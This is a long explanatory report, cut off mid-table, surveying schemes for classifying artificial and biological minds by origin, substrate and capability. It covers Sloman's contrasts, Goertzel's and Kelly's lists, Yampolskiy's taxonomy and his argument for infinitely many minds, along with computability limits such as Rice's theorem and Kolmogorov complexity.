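# Classifying artificial minds by origin, substrate and capability

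## What does it mean to classify artificial minds?

Classifying artificial minds means sorting AI systems, and other minds that people have made or might make, into kinds. Writers on the subject mostly sort them by origin, substrate and capability. Origin is the process that produced a mind. Substrate is the physical material and machinery it runs on. Capability is what it can do under stated conditions, as distinct from what it tends to do.

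The phrase "the space of possible minds", which recurs in this literature, comes from a 1984 paper by the British philosopher Aaron Sloman. In *The Space of Possible Minds*, Shanahan (2018) includes in that space Earth's animals, extraterrestrial intelligence, creatures that could have evolved but never did, and every form of AI that people might build. It is easy to sort such a wide range into groups, but harder to tell whether the groups reflect real divisions among minds or only what designers chose to build and classifiers chose to examine.

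### What counts as a mind, and what counts as a kind

There is no agreed definition of "mind", so anyone who classifies minds has to choose one first. In *The Universe of Minds*, the computer scientist Yampolskiy (2014) defines a mind as "an instantiated intelligence with a knowledgebase about its environment", and excludes anything that cannot actively interact with its surroundings, such as a rock. Shanahan similarly defines an agent as a program or robot with sensory input, some form of action, and a component that decides how to act on what it perceives.

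From here on, this report combines the two and uses "mind" to mean a system that takes in information, keeps some of it and uses it to choose what to do. This definition is deliberately broad and makes no claim about consciousness. It includes a thermostat that records how people adjusted it on past evenings and sets the heating accordingly, which will seem odd to readers who reserve the word for things that feel or understand. But it lets us compare a chess program with a piece of brain tissue without first settling whether either has experiences, for which, as Yampolskiy notes, no one has a definitive test.

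One can sort minds into classes or place them along dimensions. The author J. Storrs Hall sorted them into classes by ability, from "hypohuman" (less capable than people) to "hyperhuman" (much more powerful than people). The Czech computer scientist Ivan Havel preferred dimensions, and imagined a space with one axis for every conceivable ability, in which each person, machine or network is a single point. An axis can be divided into classes, but someone has to choose where to divide it. The choice is obvious if systems form clusters with gaps between them, but if they are spread evenly, a boundary such as "human level" is a convention that could have been placed a little further along.

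A natural kind, such as gold, is a grouping that exists whether or not anyone defines it. Natural kinds matter because they support generalisation. A chemist who has measured the melting point of one sample of pure gold can rely on that figure for the next sample. Things that weigh less than a kilogram are not a natural kind, and the melting point of one does not predict the melting point of another. Philosophers disagree about what makes a kind natural, but for any category of minds, one can ask whether findings about some members hold for the rest.

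### Programs and universal machines

Much of the literature treats minds as programs. A program is a finite list of instructions that a machine can carry out without any judgement of its own. Turing (1936) made this idea exact in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*. His imaginary machine has a finite number of internal states and a tape divided into squares, each with room for one symbol. At every step the machine scans one square. Its current state and the symbol on that square determine which symbol it writes, whether it moves left, moves right or stays, and which state it enters next. A rule therefore has five parts, and a program is a finite table of such rules. Four rules are enough for a machine that prints 0 and 1 alternately, endlessly. Under one of them, a machine in state 1 that scans a blank square writes 0, moves right and enters state 2.

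Turing then turned these tables into numbers. He spelled out each rule in a small fixed alphabet and replaced every letter with a digit. The rule just given becomes 313325311, and the whole four-rule machine becomes a 47-digit number. One can recover the whole machine from its number, but not the number from the machine's behaviour. Even machines this simple can have different programs and behave identically, because adding a rule that is never used changes the number but not the output.

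The paper also describes a universal Turing machine, which reads any other machine's description from its tape and prints whatever that machine would have printed. An ordinary laptop is a rough physical version of it, because the same hardware can run a spreadsheet or a chess game depending on which program it reads. Unlike a laptop, Turing's machine has an endless tape and all the time it needs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* points out that some functions that are computable in his sense might need more memory than all the atoms in the universe could provide. His theory also covers only what a machine can compute, not how it does so or how fast.

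One can consider a program apart from the machine that runs it, which matters for classification. Yampolskiy builds on this by arguing that if materialism is true, accurate software simulations of human and animal minds must be possible, and so the space of all minds is the space of programs that show intelligence when run. Materialism implies that a brain is a physical thing, but his argument also needs the premise that a Turing machine can compute whatever the brain does, closely enough to matter.

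### Four origins

The three origins on Yampolskiy's main list are copying an existing mind, evolution, and explicit design. The list has no separate entry for training, the process that produces most of what people now call AI. Adding training makes four origins, each with an example.

A designed system follows rules that its makers wrote down. In a hand-written chess program, for example, the programmers supply the rules of the game, a procedure that looks ahead through possible moves and replies, and a formula that scores the positions at the end of each line (so much for a queen, so much for a safe king). The program plays the move that leads to the best score. The representations in a designed system also come from its engineers' heads. Shanahan, who began his career in this tradition, known as symbolic AI, recalls that critics such as the roboticist Rodney Brooks complained about this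 because they thought representations should come from an agent's contact with the world.

Artificial evolution produces a system by repeated variation and selection. *Evolution of Adaptive Behaviour in Robots by Means of Darwinian Selection* (Floreano and Keller, 2010) describes a controller evolved this way for a small two-wheeled robot in a looping maze. Eight distance sensors fed eight input neurons (simple simulated units), which fed two output neurons, one per wheel. A string of bits, the robot's genome, set the strength of each connection. The experimenters started with random genomes, so the earliest robots moved at random. They scored every robot on how well it got round the maze, recombined the best robots' genomes in pairs, introduced a few random changes and tested the next generation. They did this in three separate populations of 80, and in fewer than 100 generations most of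 the robots drove without collisions.

The score did not specify some of the behaviors that evolved. The robots were round and could drive either way, yet the best ones in every population drove with the six-sensor side in front rather than the two-sensor side. They also settled at about half their top speed, because their sensors refreshed only every 300 milliseconds and a faster robot reached the wall too soon. Whether such a controller "keeps" information is arguable, since its connections hold only what selection left in them and do not change while the robot drives. In a clearer case from a related experiment, robots with a simulated battery evolved an internal representation of their surroundings, combined it with the battery level, and went home to recharge when about 10% of the energy remained.

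**Training** means automatically adjusting a network's weights, the numbers that set how strongly one unit affects another, to improve the network's score on data or tasks. The usual procedure runs the network on examples, measures the error, works out how each weight contributed to it, adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce it, and repeats. Shanahan watched an early system of this type, DeepMind's Atari player, learn Space Invaders. It was useless for hours but eventually became very good. The example here is an agent built on a language model, a network that developers first trained to predict the next piece of text in an enormous body of writing and then trained further on tasks. An ordinary hand-written program passes the model a goal, carries out the commands it produces and feeds back the results.

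An emulation, or upload, is a program that copies the working of a particular brain closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. Nobody has emulated a human brain. To do so, engineers would have to record the brain's structure in enough detail, write software that reproduces how its parts affect one another, and run the result on a computer. They would have designed the simulator but not the mind in it, whose contents would come from natural evolution and one person's life.

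These origins are easy to combine. The maze robot's controller is also a network with weights, and it differs from a trained network only in how those weights were found. Evolution keeps the better of many random variants, while training calculates which way to move each weight. *Emergence of Polymorphic Mating Strategies in Robot Colonies* describes simulated robots shaped by both methods. They learned to forage, wait and mate through reinforcement learning, a form of training on reward, while evolution set the five weights that decided which of these behaviours a robot would use.

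### A dish of neurons that plays Pong

The remaining example fits none of the four origins cleanly. *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience* (Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment in which brain cells were grown on a chip dense with electrodes and connected to a simulation of the arcade game Pong. Some cultures came from mouse embryos and some from human stem cells. Eight electrodes conveyed the ball's position through the location and rate of their pulses. Activity in some regions of the culture moved the paddle up, and activity in others moved it down. All the electrodes delivered one brief, predictable burst after a hit, while a miss led to four seconds of unpredictable stimulation. The experimenters were testing the theory that nervous systems act to make their own input more predictable, and they expected the cells to change their activity to avoid the unpredictable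 stimulation.

The team ran 399 sessions in all, comparing these cultures with chips that held no cells, cultures that received no information about the ball, and a simulated paddle under random control. Only the cultures that received both information and feedback had longer rallies in the last fifteen minutes than in the first five. The human cells began worse than the empty chips and finished slightly ahead of the mouse cells. "Sentience" in the title means only responsiveness to sensory impressions through adaptive internal processes, a definition many machines would meet. The working sense of "mind" requires only learning, and the comparison with the controls is decent evidence that the cultures learned.

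Natural evolution gave this player's cells their way of adapting, while people turned stem cells into neurons, laid out the electrodes and chose the feedback. In later work, software also helped design the setup. In *Embodied Neurocomputation*, Zhou, Tanneberg and colleagues (2026) used 26 cultures to steer a simulated agent towards food along an odour gradient. With the help of an automated optimiser, they tried 1,296 ways of encoding the odour as pulses over 4,000 hours of interaction and found 12 that consistently produced learning. They reserve "training" for the algorithmic adjustment of artificial networks and call what the cells do "learning". Scientific American's *Human neurons on a chip learned to play Doom*, on work by the same company, Cortical Labs, uses "training" for the neurons too. Whether the dish counts as a trained system thus depends partly on whose vocabulary one adopts.

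### Five systems, three groupings

| System | Origin | Substrate | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess program | Design | Digital computer | Plays one game, at its best far above any human |
| Robot controller | Evolution | Digital computer, in or linked to a robot | Steers one small robot in the setting it evolved for |
| Language-model agent | Training, inside a designed program | Digital computers | Many tasks that people can state in words |
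| Brain emulation (hypothetical) | Emulation | Digital computer | Roughly what the copied person could do |
| Neuron culture | Mixed | Living cells on an electrode chip | Longer Pong rallies than the controls |

Four of these five systems share a type of substrate, and the neuron culture is the exception. Breadth of capability groups them differently, since the agent and the emulation can do many tasks, while the chess program, the robot controller and the culture each do one. All five differ in origin, so grouping any of them by origin requires deciding which similarities matter. One could pair the emulation with a culture of human neurons because the way both work comes from the natural evolution of the human brain, although they differ sharply in substrate and breadth of capability. It would be just as reasonable to pair the robot controller with the language-model agent, because both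 are networks whose weights nobody wrote by hand.

The capability grouping also depends on the test. In a chess tournament, the hand-written chess program wins, the emulation of an ordinary person finishes well below it, and the robot controller and the culture cannot play. If the task is to plan a journey, the chess program cannot do it either.

Some systems have mixed substrates, although substrate seems the firmest of the three criteria. About 200,000 human neurons on a chip played the shooting game Doom, not very well, in a video that Smithsonian Magazine's *A Clump of Human Brain Cells on a Computer Chip* dates to February. According to Scientific American, an independent researcher had paired the cells with a standard learning algorithm, and the pair did better than the algorithm alone. The cells probably contributed something, but the player was a combination of tissue and software.

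The labels also support different inferences. If a system runs entirely on a digital computer, someone with access to its files can copy it exactly, stop it and restart it. This is true of the chess program and would be true of the emulation, but it doesn't indicate how well either plays chess. One can expect living cultures to vary from dish to dish, which is why Zhou and colleagues tested each setting on several cultures at once. One can also expect them to die, and Cortical Labs' units keep neurons alive for up to six months. The maze robots support at least one modest generalisation about evolved systems, that selection will exploit features of the body and sensors that were not part of the score. But training does much the same, so this may be true of automatic search in general rather than evolution in particular.

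## Which classifications have been proposed?

Logicians have long required that a classification divide by one principle at a time, that its classes not overlap, and that it have a place for every case. A shop that shelved its books under "French", "paperbacks" and "novels" would fail all three requirements. It would be dividing by language, binding and genre at once, a French paperback novel could go on any of the shelves, and an English hardback dictionary could not go on any of them. If a classification of minds has the same faults, two careful people can put the same system in different classes, and neither learns much from the label. A classification can also meet all three requirements and still be uninformative, as it would be if it sorted AI systems by the first letter of their names.

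### More than one boundary

In *The Structure of the Space of Possible Minds*, Sloman (1984) rejected a simple division between things with minds and things without them. Ball (2022), who quotes the paper at length in *The Book of Minds*, gives Sloman's reasons: adults differ from infants, people differ from chimpanzees, dogs and mice, and all of these differ from machines. Even identical computers can behave very differently if they run different programs. Sloman concluded that many boundaries run through the space of possible minds, which is "not a continuum, nor is it a dichotomy". He also expected the space to have many extremes, so a single line from the thermostat to the human being would not describe it.

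He set two tasks for anyone mapping this space. The first was to survey what different systems can and cannot do, including things an observer cannot see, such as recognising a face or appreciating a poem. The second was to explain those abilities by the systems' internal machinery. The survey alone would not be enough, because different machinery can produce the same ability, as when a person and a chess program find the same move. He suggested explaining the abilities in terms of virtual machines, which are machines made of software. Engineers can describe how a word processor's documents, cursor and undo list affect one another, for example, without mentioning the chips that run it.

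Yampolskiy lists fifteen properties by which Sloman divided the space of possible minds, nearly all of them contrasts. A system can be fixed, like a mechanical thermostat, or reprogrammable, like a laptop. It can have only motives, or it can also have motives about other motives (meta-motives), such as wanting to be rid of a craving for cigarettes. Other contrasts are whether a system is serial or parallel, whether it can postpone goals, and whether it can model other minds.

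Most of these contrasts meet the three requirements individually. Together they give each mind a profile, so nobody has to choose a single class for it. A few work less well. Yampolskiy pairs "distributed" with "fundamentally parallel", though they are not obvious opposites, and it is unclear whether a program that engineers can send from one computer to another is moving or stationary.

In *An Alternative to Working on Machine Consciousness*, Sloman himself later pointed out a deeper problem with the contrast between self-aware systems and the rest. A program that checks whether two of its memory slots hold the same value is using information about its own state. If that is enough for self-awareness, almost every program and every living thing is self-aware. Sloman therefore described a more demanding form of self-awareness, in which some parts of a system observe the others while they work,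 describe what is happening in general terms (for example, that the current problem is harder than earlier ones) and keep those descriptions for later use. A system could meet some of these conditions and fail others, so the contrast involves several distinctions.

### Jumps between designs

Sloman (1996) argued in *What sort of architecture is required for a human-like agent?* that some differences between designs are gradual and others are jumps. Increasing processing speed is a gradual change. Adding a notation that lets a system nest structures to any depth is a jump.

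His most useful example is the jump from reactive to deliberative control. In a purely reactive system, every response happens as soon as its trigger appears, unless another reaction blocks it. Such a system can be complicated, with many reactions running at once, but unlike a deliberative system, it cannot represent several possible actions, compare them and choose one before acting. How many steps a system looks ahead is a matter of degree, but looking ahead at all requires some way to represent an action it has not taken, which a system either has or lacks.

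This is a good candidate for a division that exists whether or not anyone draws it. But Sloman offered little support for it. He appealed to examples and to differences between software designs, and admitted that researchers knew little about the range of possible architectures. The boundary can also be hard to detect from behavior. He suggested that deer, which can run with the herd soon after birth, may have essentially reactive control. Someone who classified animals only by how well they escape predators could put a reactive animal and a deliberative one in the same class.

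The 1996 paper also pairs the space of designs with what Sloman called niche space, where a niche is a set of requirements that a design might have to meet. Several designs can suit one niche, and one design can do well in one niche and badly in another, so comparing designs usually means weighing trade-offs. A machine that passed the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation, might still be unable to learn to fly an airliner. So "more advanced" has no clear meaning until someone specifies the niche.

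Sloman was also interested in which designs can turn into others. A tadpole becomes a frog and an infant can become a physicist, but he doubted that any treatment of a frog's egg would produce a giraffe. That change would need many generations of evolution, if it is possible at all, and the equivalent change in a machine would need major re-engineering. One could therefore group minds by what they can become through learning and development alone. Under every other scheme, learning can alter a mind's architecture and so move it from one class to another during its life, and this grouping would help with that problem.

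### Named kinds of mind

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel listed eight kinds of mind in his 2006 book *The Hidden Pattern*. He distinguished most of them by embodiment, meaning the relation between a mind and the body or bodies it controls. In Yampolskiy's summary, a singly embodied mind controls one physical or simulated system, a multiply embodied mind controls several disconnected ones, and a flexibly embodied mind controls a changing number. A non-embodied mind runs on physical hardware but does not use a body in the traditional way. A body-centred mind consists of patterns that emerge between a physical system and its environment. A mindplex is a set of collaborating units, each of which is itself a mind. Goertzel also distinguished quantum from classical minds by the physics their embodiment relies on.

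These eight kinds are based on at least four different questions: how many bodies a mind has, how it relates to them, whether its parts are minds, and which physics it depends on. The kinds therefore overlap. A dog is singly embodied and presumably classical, and on some theories of cognition it is also body-centred. Classifying minds separately on each question would avoid this overlap. The number of bodies would then divide minds fairly well into four classes: none, one, a fixed number above one, and a changing number. This division still requires a definition of a body. If any physical system that a mind controls counts, a person driving a car has a second body until they park, and would be flexibly embodied.

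Kevin Kelly's *A Taxonomy of Minds*, posted on his website The Technium in 2007, is looser still. Its 29 entries include a very fast human mind, a mind that can access its own source code, a half-human, half-machine mind, and "guardian angels", minds devoted to improving one person's mind and useless to anyone else. Kelly wanted to make it easier to imagine how a mind could be superior to ours. He warned that the entries were in no order, might contradict one another, and mixed examples with classes.

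Parts of the list still come close to a proper division. Kelly includes minds with both general intelligence and self-awareness, minds with only general intelligence, and minds with only self-awareness. Adding minds with neither, such as a chess program, would complete the set. He also lists minds that can create a greater mind, and minds that can create a greater mind which in turn creates a greater one. These two entries overlap, since every member of the second group belongs to the first.

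Kelly stated a principle that could have organised the whole list. He assumed that no mind can do everything perfectly, so a mind that is stronger in one respect will be weaker in another, and different kinds of mind will reflect different trade-offs. A few entries fit this idea, such as "Storebit", a mind based mainly on vast memory, and "anticipators", which specialise in prediction. Most entries, such as cyborgs and minds that use quantum computing, are not defined by a trade-off.

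### Profiles and combinations

In his 2009 book *Mind Making*, Patrick Roberts listed ten abilities or traits that a mind may or may not have. A mind may have more than one means to the same end and be able to switch between them. It may be able to gain and lose ideas, doubt its beliefs, sense its own physical condition, and preserve or reproduce itself. It may also understand other minds, recognise the ones it was designed to cooperate with, learn from experience, feel, and share beliefs.

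Roberts's list is a reasonable checklist for describing a system, but it does not sort minds into kinds. Ten independent yes-or-no answers would give each mind exactly one of 1,024 profiles, but these answers are not independent. It is hard to see, for example, how a mind could gain new ideas without learning anything. Roberts also asked how well a mind does some of the things on the list, which is a matter of degree. Under "feel" he offered only a guess, that a machine as intelligent as a person would lack our conscious experience, and his entry includes no way to check it.

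Yampolskiy surveys Hall's ladder of ability, Havel's space of axes and a diagram by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky that puts all humans in one tiny circle. His own scheme is more structured and divides minds by design, knowledge and embodiment. He classifies designs by origin, listing copying, evolution, explicit design and the Boltzmann brain, a complete mind that forms when particles happen to fall into the right arrangement. He classifies knowledge by what a mind starts with, which may be nothing, so that it must acquire all its knowledge, a large body of universal knowledge, or specialised knowledge of one or more domains. He gives no comparable list of classes for embodiment, but he allows both virtual and physical bodies.

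Four origins, three kinds of starting knowledge and two kinds of body give 24 combinations. Yampolskiy applies each principle separately, so a mind that is hard to classify by one can still be classified by the others. For example, the culture of neurons that played Pong has a mixed origin, but it clearly began with no knowledge of the game and had a virtual body, the paddle.

He is less strict about systems that engineers have built. His main groups include brain emulators, biologically inspired architectures, symbol systems and emergent systems, but these overlap, since a brain emulator is surely also inspired by biology. He also says that we can classify all minds by free will and consciousness. But without a definitive test for consciousness, dividing minds into conscious and unconscious could satisfy all three logical requirements and still be unusable.

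The revised version, Yampolskiy (2023), in *Taxonomies of Intelligence*, follows the same plan. It treats minds as software, reviews existing taxonomies and proposes "intellectology" as a field for studying minds. It cites the same taxonomies he surveyed in 2014. The new references include an article on the language model GPT-4 and his own work on the differences between human and machine intelligence, tests for machine consciousness and whether people can control AI. He also cites his paper on attributing an output to the algorithm that produced it. That paper is relevant to a question he left open in 2014, whether one can work out a mind's origin from its design or actions.

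### Five thousand copies of one agent

Suppose a company runs 5,000 copies of a language-model agent. All of them use the same weights, which stay fixed while the agents work. Each copy has its own instructions and notes and controls its own simulated computer. The copies can message one another, and the company starts more when demand rises and shuts some down when it falls.

Each copy is a mind in the working sense, since it keeps information in its notes and acts on that information. The whole fleet is also a mind if messages between copies affect what the others do. The schemes give different results depending on whether one classifies a single copy or the fleet.

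| Scheme | One copy | The whole fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Sloman's contrasts | Writes serially; both fixed and reprogrammable | Works in parallel; both fixed and reprogrammable |
| Goertzel's kinds | Singly embodied, classical | Flexibly embodied, classical, a mindplex |
| Kelly's list | Perhaps general intelligence without self-awareness | Global mind, hive mind or united clones |
| Roberts's abilities | Learns within its own task; may be unable to preserve itself | Can spread what one copy learns; survives the loss of any copy |
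| Yampolskiy's division | Origin unclear; broad starting knowledge; virtual body | Origin unclear; broad starting knowledge; many virtual bodies |

The model is both fixed and reprogrammable because its weights do not change during use, but an operator can give a copy a different job by rewriting a paragraph of its instructions. Sloman's contrast works for a thermostat and a laptop, but here the classification depends on whether one looks at the weights or the instructions.

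Goertzel's scheme puts the fleet in three classes at once, which does little harm because the classes are based on different questions. Kelly's list is harder to apply. It distinguishes a global mind, which is a large "supercritical" mind made of "subcritical" brains, from a hive mind, whose parts are themselves supercritical, but Kelly did not say what a mind needs to be critical. He also listed minds that can clone themselves and remain in unity with their clones. The copies in the fleet share their weights but not their notes, and it is unclear whether that counts as unity.

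Yampolskiy's categories of origin produce the strangest result. They have no entry for training, so one could call the agent designed, because engineers chose the network and the training goal, or evolved, because an automatic search found the weights. If engineers start one copy and duplicate it while it is running, the duplicate belongs with uploads because it comes from an existing mind. The original does not, although the two are identical at that moment. If the engineers instead start both from a stored file, neither comes from an existing mind, since Yampolskiy holds that a string of digits is not a mind until something runs it. The label would then depend on how the company launched its software, which doesn't affect what either copy can do.

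The agent's classification by initial knowledge also depends on when its existence began. It belongs in the class with no initial knowledge if it began with training, and in the class with broad knowledge if it began when the company switched it on, because the network acquires its knowledge during training.

Under both Sloman's and Yampolskiy's accounts, the fleet could itself count as a mind. Sloman suggested in 1996 that one can regard an enduring society as a single self-modifying agent with a distributed architecture. Yampolskiy treats two minds as distinct if they differ by a single fact, so the copies become 5,000 minds once they have read different instructions. He also allows minds to exist inside other minds, so the company may be running 5,001 minds, counting the fleet itself.

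## Are there infinitely many possible minds?

Yampolskiy argues that there are infinitely many possible minds, starting from the claim that minds are programs. Turing had shown how to turn programs into whole numbers, which can be written in binary, so on this view every mind has a number. Yampolskiy then needs an identity criterion, a rule for when two minds count as the same. He uses his one-fact rule and supports it with the example of identical twins, who start from the same blueprint but have separate minds because they have had different experiences.

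Suppose that a mind, M, has a favourite number, N. If we copy M and change the copy's favourite number to N+1, the copy is a new mind under this rule. We can then copy that mind and change its number to N+2, and so on. Since there is always a next number, the rule allows infinitely many possible minds.

The set of possible minds is countably infinite, which means that an endless list can include all of them and reach each one after a finite number of steps. Such a list exists because each mind has its own whole number, and any infinite set of whole numbers can be listed this way.

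Yampolskiy also gives versions of the argument that don't vary the mind's knowledge. One varies the design by adding a delay after every computational step. The first mind waits one nanosecond, the second waits two, and so on without end. Another varies the body by adding more and more sensors or manipulators.

### What the argument assumes

Every mind in these series is finite, but the series are endless only if memory has no upper limit. A mind that uses 64 bits to store its favourite number can have only about 18 quintillion different favourites. The delay series has a problem even before memory runs out. The universe is roughly 4.4 × 10^26 nanoseconds old, a number that fits in 89 bits. A mind with a delay that long would have finished about one step since the Big Bang, and it is hard to see how it could actively interact with its surroundings, as Yampolskiy's definition requires.

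He partly concedes the point. He says there is no largest mind, but adds that if minds need a body of some kind, the largest may be a design at the physical limits of computation. If so, there is a longest string that encodes a mind, and the number of minds is finite. The number would then be infinite only if it included programs that could run on Turing's endless tape but not on any physical machine.

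If every mind can be encoded as a binary string of at most n bits, the number of possible minds is finite. There are 2^k strings of exactly k bits, so there are 2^(n+1) − 1 strings of at most n bits, including the empty string, or 15 if n is 3. For a gigabyte, which is eight billion bits, the total has about 2.4 billion digits. The number of minds is smaller, because most strings do not encode one, but it could still be very large.

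The identity criterion matters at least as much as memory. Yampolskiy acknowledges that, taken to the extreme, it implies that people become different minds whenever they learn something. He also suggests that alcohol, stress or lack of sleep can temporarily produce a different mind.

The total changes under other rules for when two minds count as the same. If minds with the same design are the same mind whatever they know, all the copies with different favourite numbers are one mind. If minds are the same when they give the same answers to the same questions, however long they take, the delay series counts as one mind, but the favourite-number series is still infinite because each copy gives a different answer when asked for its number.

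Even under Yampolskiy's own rule, the argument concerns variants of a mind rather than kinds of mind. If a car factory stamped a different serial number on each car, no two cars would be identical, but that would not show that the factory could make infinitely many models. The argument needs only one design with room to store a number. It would work just as well if M's were the only possible design, or if M were a thermostat with a memory, so it does not show how varied minds are.

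### Analogue minds

One might object that a countable infinity is too small. One of Sloman's contrasts was between continuous and discrete systems, and a program is discrete because it works in separate steps on separate symbols. An analogue device could instead store information as a voltage, which might take any value between 0 and 1 volt. The mathematician Georg Cantor showed that no list can include all such values, because for any list of endless decimals one can construct a decimal that differs from the first entry in its first digit, the second entry in its second digit, and so on. If every exact voltage made a different mind, there would be uncountably many minds, and most of them would have no number.

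The usual reply is that physical devices have finite precision. Suppose a device uses voltages between 0 and 1 volt, and random noise shifts them by about a thousandth of a volt. The device cannot reliably distinguish 0.5 volts from 0.50001 volts. It has about a thousand usable levels, and a digital computer can record which one it is in with ten bits. In some systems, tiny differences grow into large ones, but the noise grows too, so the device still cannot use the exact voltage to store information.

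I find no flaw in this reply as far as behaviour goes, but it too depends on an identity criterion, which is that a difference counts only if it can affect what a mind does.

Someone who thinks the exact physical state matters can reject this, but would have to explain why a difference the mind can never use makes it a different mind.

### Listing every mind

If minds are numbers, one can try to list them. Yampolskiy's procedure starts with an integer, such as 42, adds it to the list if it encodes a mind, and then moves on to the next integer. He says that every mind will eventually appear, but starting at 42 would miss any minds with lower numbers, so it is safer to start at 0.

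The list would have a first entry, so there would be a smallest mind. If universal Turing machines count as minds, one candidate for the smallest has four states, six symbols and 22 instructions.

Yampolskiy also concludes that minds are in theory immortal, because a mind's number always exists and anyone with enough computing power could run it again. But in that sense the lost plays of Sophocles still exist, since each of them also corresponds to a number. Nobody can read them, because nothing distinguishes their numbers from the rest. The conclusion is also hard to reconcile with his own view that a string is not a mind until something runs it.

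The hard part of the procedure is the check. Rice (1953), in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*, proved a theorem that rules out a general version of it. A set of whole numbers is recursively enumerable if some program can list its members, in any order and perhaps without ever finishing. The theorem states that if some recursively enumerable sets have a property and others lack it, no general method can take any program that lists such a set and always decide correctly whether the set has that property. The property could be "contains the number 7" or "is finite".

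The same result holds for the outputs a program produces from its inputs. It therefore extends to a mind's behaviour, because one can code everything the mind has perceived so far as one number and its next action as another.

To see why this rules out a general test for minds, suppose that being a mind depends only on behaviour, and that a testing program can always tell correctly whether another program is a mind. Take any program, A, and write a new program that first runs A silently and then, if A stops, behaves exactly like some known mind. The new program is a mind if A stops, but not if A runs forever, because then it never does anything. The tester's verdict on the new program would therefore reveal whether A stops. No program can determine this correctly for every A, a result known as the undecidability of the halting problem, so the tester cannot exist.

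Rice's theorem still allows someone to show that a particular chess program is a mind, and Rice noted that special methods will exist for particular functions. The theorem does not cover properties of a program's text, such as whether the text is shorter than a megabyte. It also does not apply directly to the working sense of "mind", which requires a system to keep information and so depends partly on what happens inside the system. But checking whether a program meets that requirement is hardly easier, because no general method can decide whether a program will ever reach the instruction that stores something.

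The theorem also assumes unlimited memory. A machine with n bits of memory has at most 2^n states. If it runs without new input, then within 2^n steps it must either stop or return to an earlier state and repeat itself forever, so in principle one could find out which by watching it. In practice this could take far too long, because even 300 bits allow more states than there are atoms in the observable universe.

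### What a time limit would miss

Yampolskiy suggests avoiding the problem by setting an arbitrary time limit on the check. Suppose the check runs each program for an hour, and M needs 1,000 steps to show it is a mind. Every version of M with a delay of more than 3.6 seconds per step then fails, so the check accepts at most the first 3.6 billion minds in his delay series and rejects the infinitely many that follow.

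A better check could read the program's text and detect the delay. But it can read only a limited amount of text in an hour, so it would have to give the same result for all longer programs that begin with the same text. The time limit can also make the check accept programs that are not minds, such as one that acts like a mind for an hour and then prints zeros forever.

Rice described a method that avoids a fixed limit. It runs all programs side by side, giving each more and more time, and lists a program as soon as its output meets one of a set of finite conditions. If a program counts as a mind once it passes any one of certain finite tests, this method eventually lists every mind. But the list is not in numerical order, and nobody can tell whether a missing program will appear later.

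Even with unlimited time, this method fails for some definitions of a mind. If a mind must produce infinitely many different outputs, no program can list all the minds and nothing else, because Rice proved that this is impossible for any class made up only of infinite sets.

### How complicated is a mind?

A mind's place on the list depends on the size of its number, which is a poor guide to how complicated the mind is. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that prints it, in some fixed programming language. A string of a million 0s is long but has low complexity, because a short program can print it. Complexity is almost certainly high for the results of a million coin tosses, which usually have no description much shorter than the results themselves.

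Yampolskiy proposes applying this measure to the strings that encode minds. He calls a mind "elegant" if its string has a much shorter description, and "efficient" if its string is the most efficient representation of that mind. Few strings of any kind are elegant, because there are far fewer short descriptions than long strings. Fewer than 1 in 500 strings of a given length have a description at least ten bits shorter.

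No program can calculate the Kolmogorov complexity of every string. If one could, a second program could use it to go through all strings in order and print the first one with a complexity above a billion bits. The second program could be far shorter than a billion bits, but by definition no program that short can print that string. (If the first program were itself very long, one could replace a billion with a larger number.) Compressing a file gives an upper limit on its complexity, but someone might always find a shorter description.

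The choice of programming language also affects the result, but only by a limited amount. Adding an interpreter lets a program written in one language run in another. The interpreter's length is the same for every string, so it can make a large difference for short strings but little for very long ones.

Kolmogorov complexity measures the length of a mind's shortest description, not its ability. Giving a mind a random million-digit favourite number can make it far more complex without making it more capable. Conversely, a program that tries every possible answer until one works can be very short. As Yampolskiy points out, a mind with infinite computing resources could solve any problem this way, although physical limits make the method impractical for most real problems.

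### Are most possible minds inhuman?

Yampolskiy expects the study of minds to highlight the "inhumanity of most possible minds". He treats the roughly 100 billion people who have ever lived as a tiny, fixed part of an infinite space. In *Artificial Fun*, Ziesche and Yampolskiy (2016) regard the space of possible minds as the set of possible cognitive algorithms, of which human minds can perform only a limited number. They conclude from this that most possible minds are more intelligent than human minds.

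The claim about inhumanity is true in a weak sense. If one lists infinitely many minds in any order, the share made up by those 100 billion people shrinks towards zero as the list gets longer. But this is true of any finite group, and a mind outside the group need not be alien. An emulation of your neighbour with a favourite number too long for any brain to remember would also be outside the group. If such emulations count as human, there are infinitely many possible human minds, and the argument no longer works.

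The claim about intelligence does not follow. A mind that uses an algorithm no human can perform may be cleverer than people, or it may be worse at everything. Adding longer and longer delays to an emulation of a person produces infinitely many minds that are slower than the person. If there are also infinitely many minds more intelligent than the person, counting cannot show which group is the majority.

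A random draw in which every mind has the same chance can't settle the matter if there is a countable infinity of possible minds. Standard probability theory requires the probabilities of all the separate outcomes to add up to 1, and equal probabilities can't do that. The University of Pittsburgh's *HPS 0628 Paradox* discusses the equivalent for whole numbers, a lottery machine in which every number has the same very small probability, ε. If ε is one in a billion, the first two billion numbers already have a total probability of 2, and any other value above zero also leads to a total above 1. If ε is zero, the total is 0 instead of 1.

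*Non-Archimedean Probability* (2011) presents another theory of probability, which allows a fair lottery on the whole numbers by using infinitesimals, quantities above zero but smaller than any ordinary fraction. The probability of a set is a kind of count of its members divided by a kind of count of all the numbers. The paper also considers the intuition that this probability should match the set's share of the first n numbers as n grows, which would make odd and even numbers equally likely. But that share depends on taking the numbers in their usual order, and minds have no usual order.

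The proportion of an infinite set that has some property can depend on the order in which its members are counted. Norton (2018), in *Eternal inflation*, examines this problem in cosmology, where some theories predict infinitely many universes and physicists want to know whether universes like ours are typical. He quotes an example from the physicist Alan Guth. In the usual order, half of the whole numbers are odd. The order 1, 3, 2, 5, 7, 4, 9, 11, 6 and so on also includes every number exactly once, but the share of odd numbers approaches two thirds.

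The same thing happens with minds. Start with an emulation of an ordinary person. Let F1, F2, F3 and so on be versions that can hold one, two, three or more extra items in mind at once, and suppose that this makes them more intelligent. Let S1, S2, S3 and so on be versions with longer and longer delays, and suppose that this makes them less intelligent. Here are two ways to list the same minds:

| Order | First nine minds | More intelligent than the person |
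|---|---|---|
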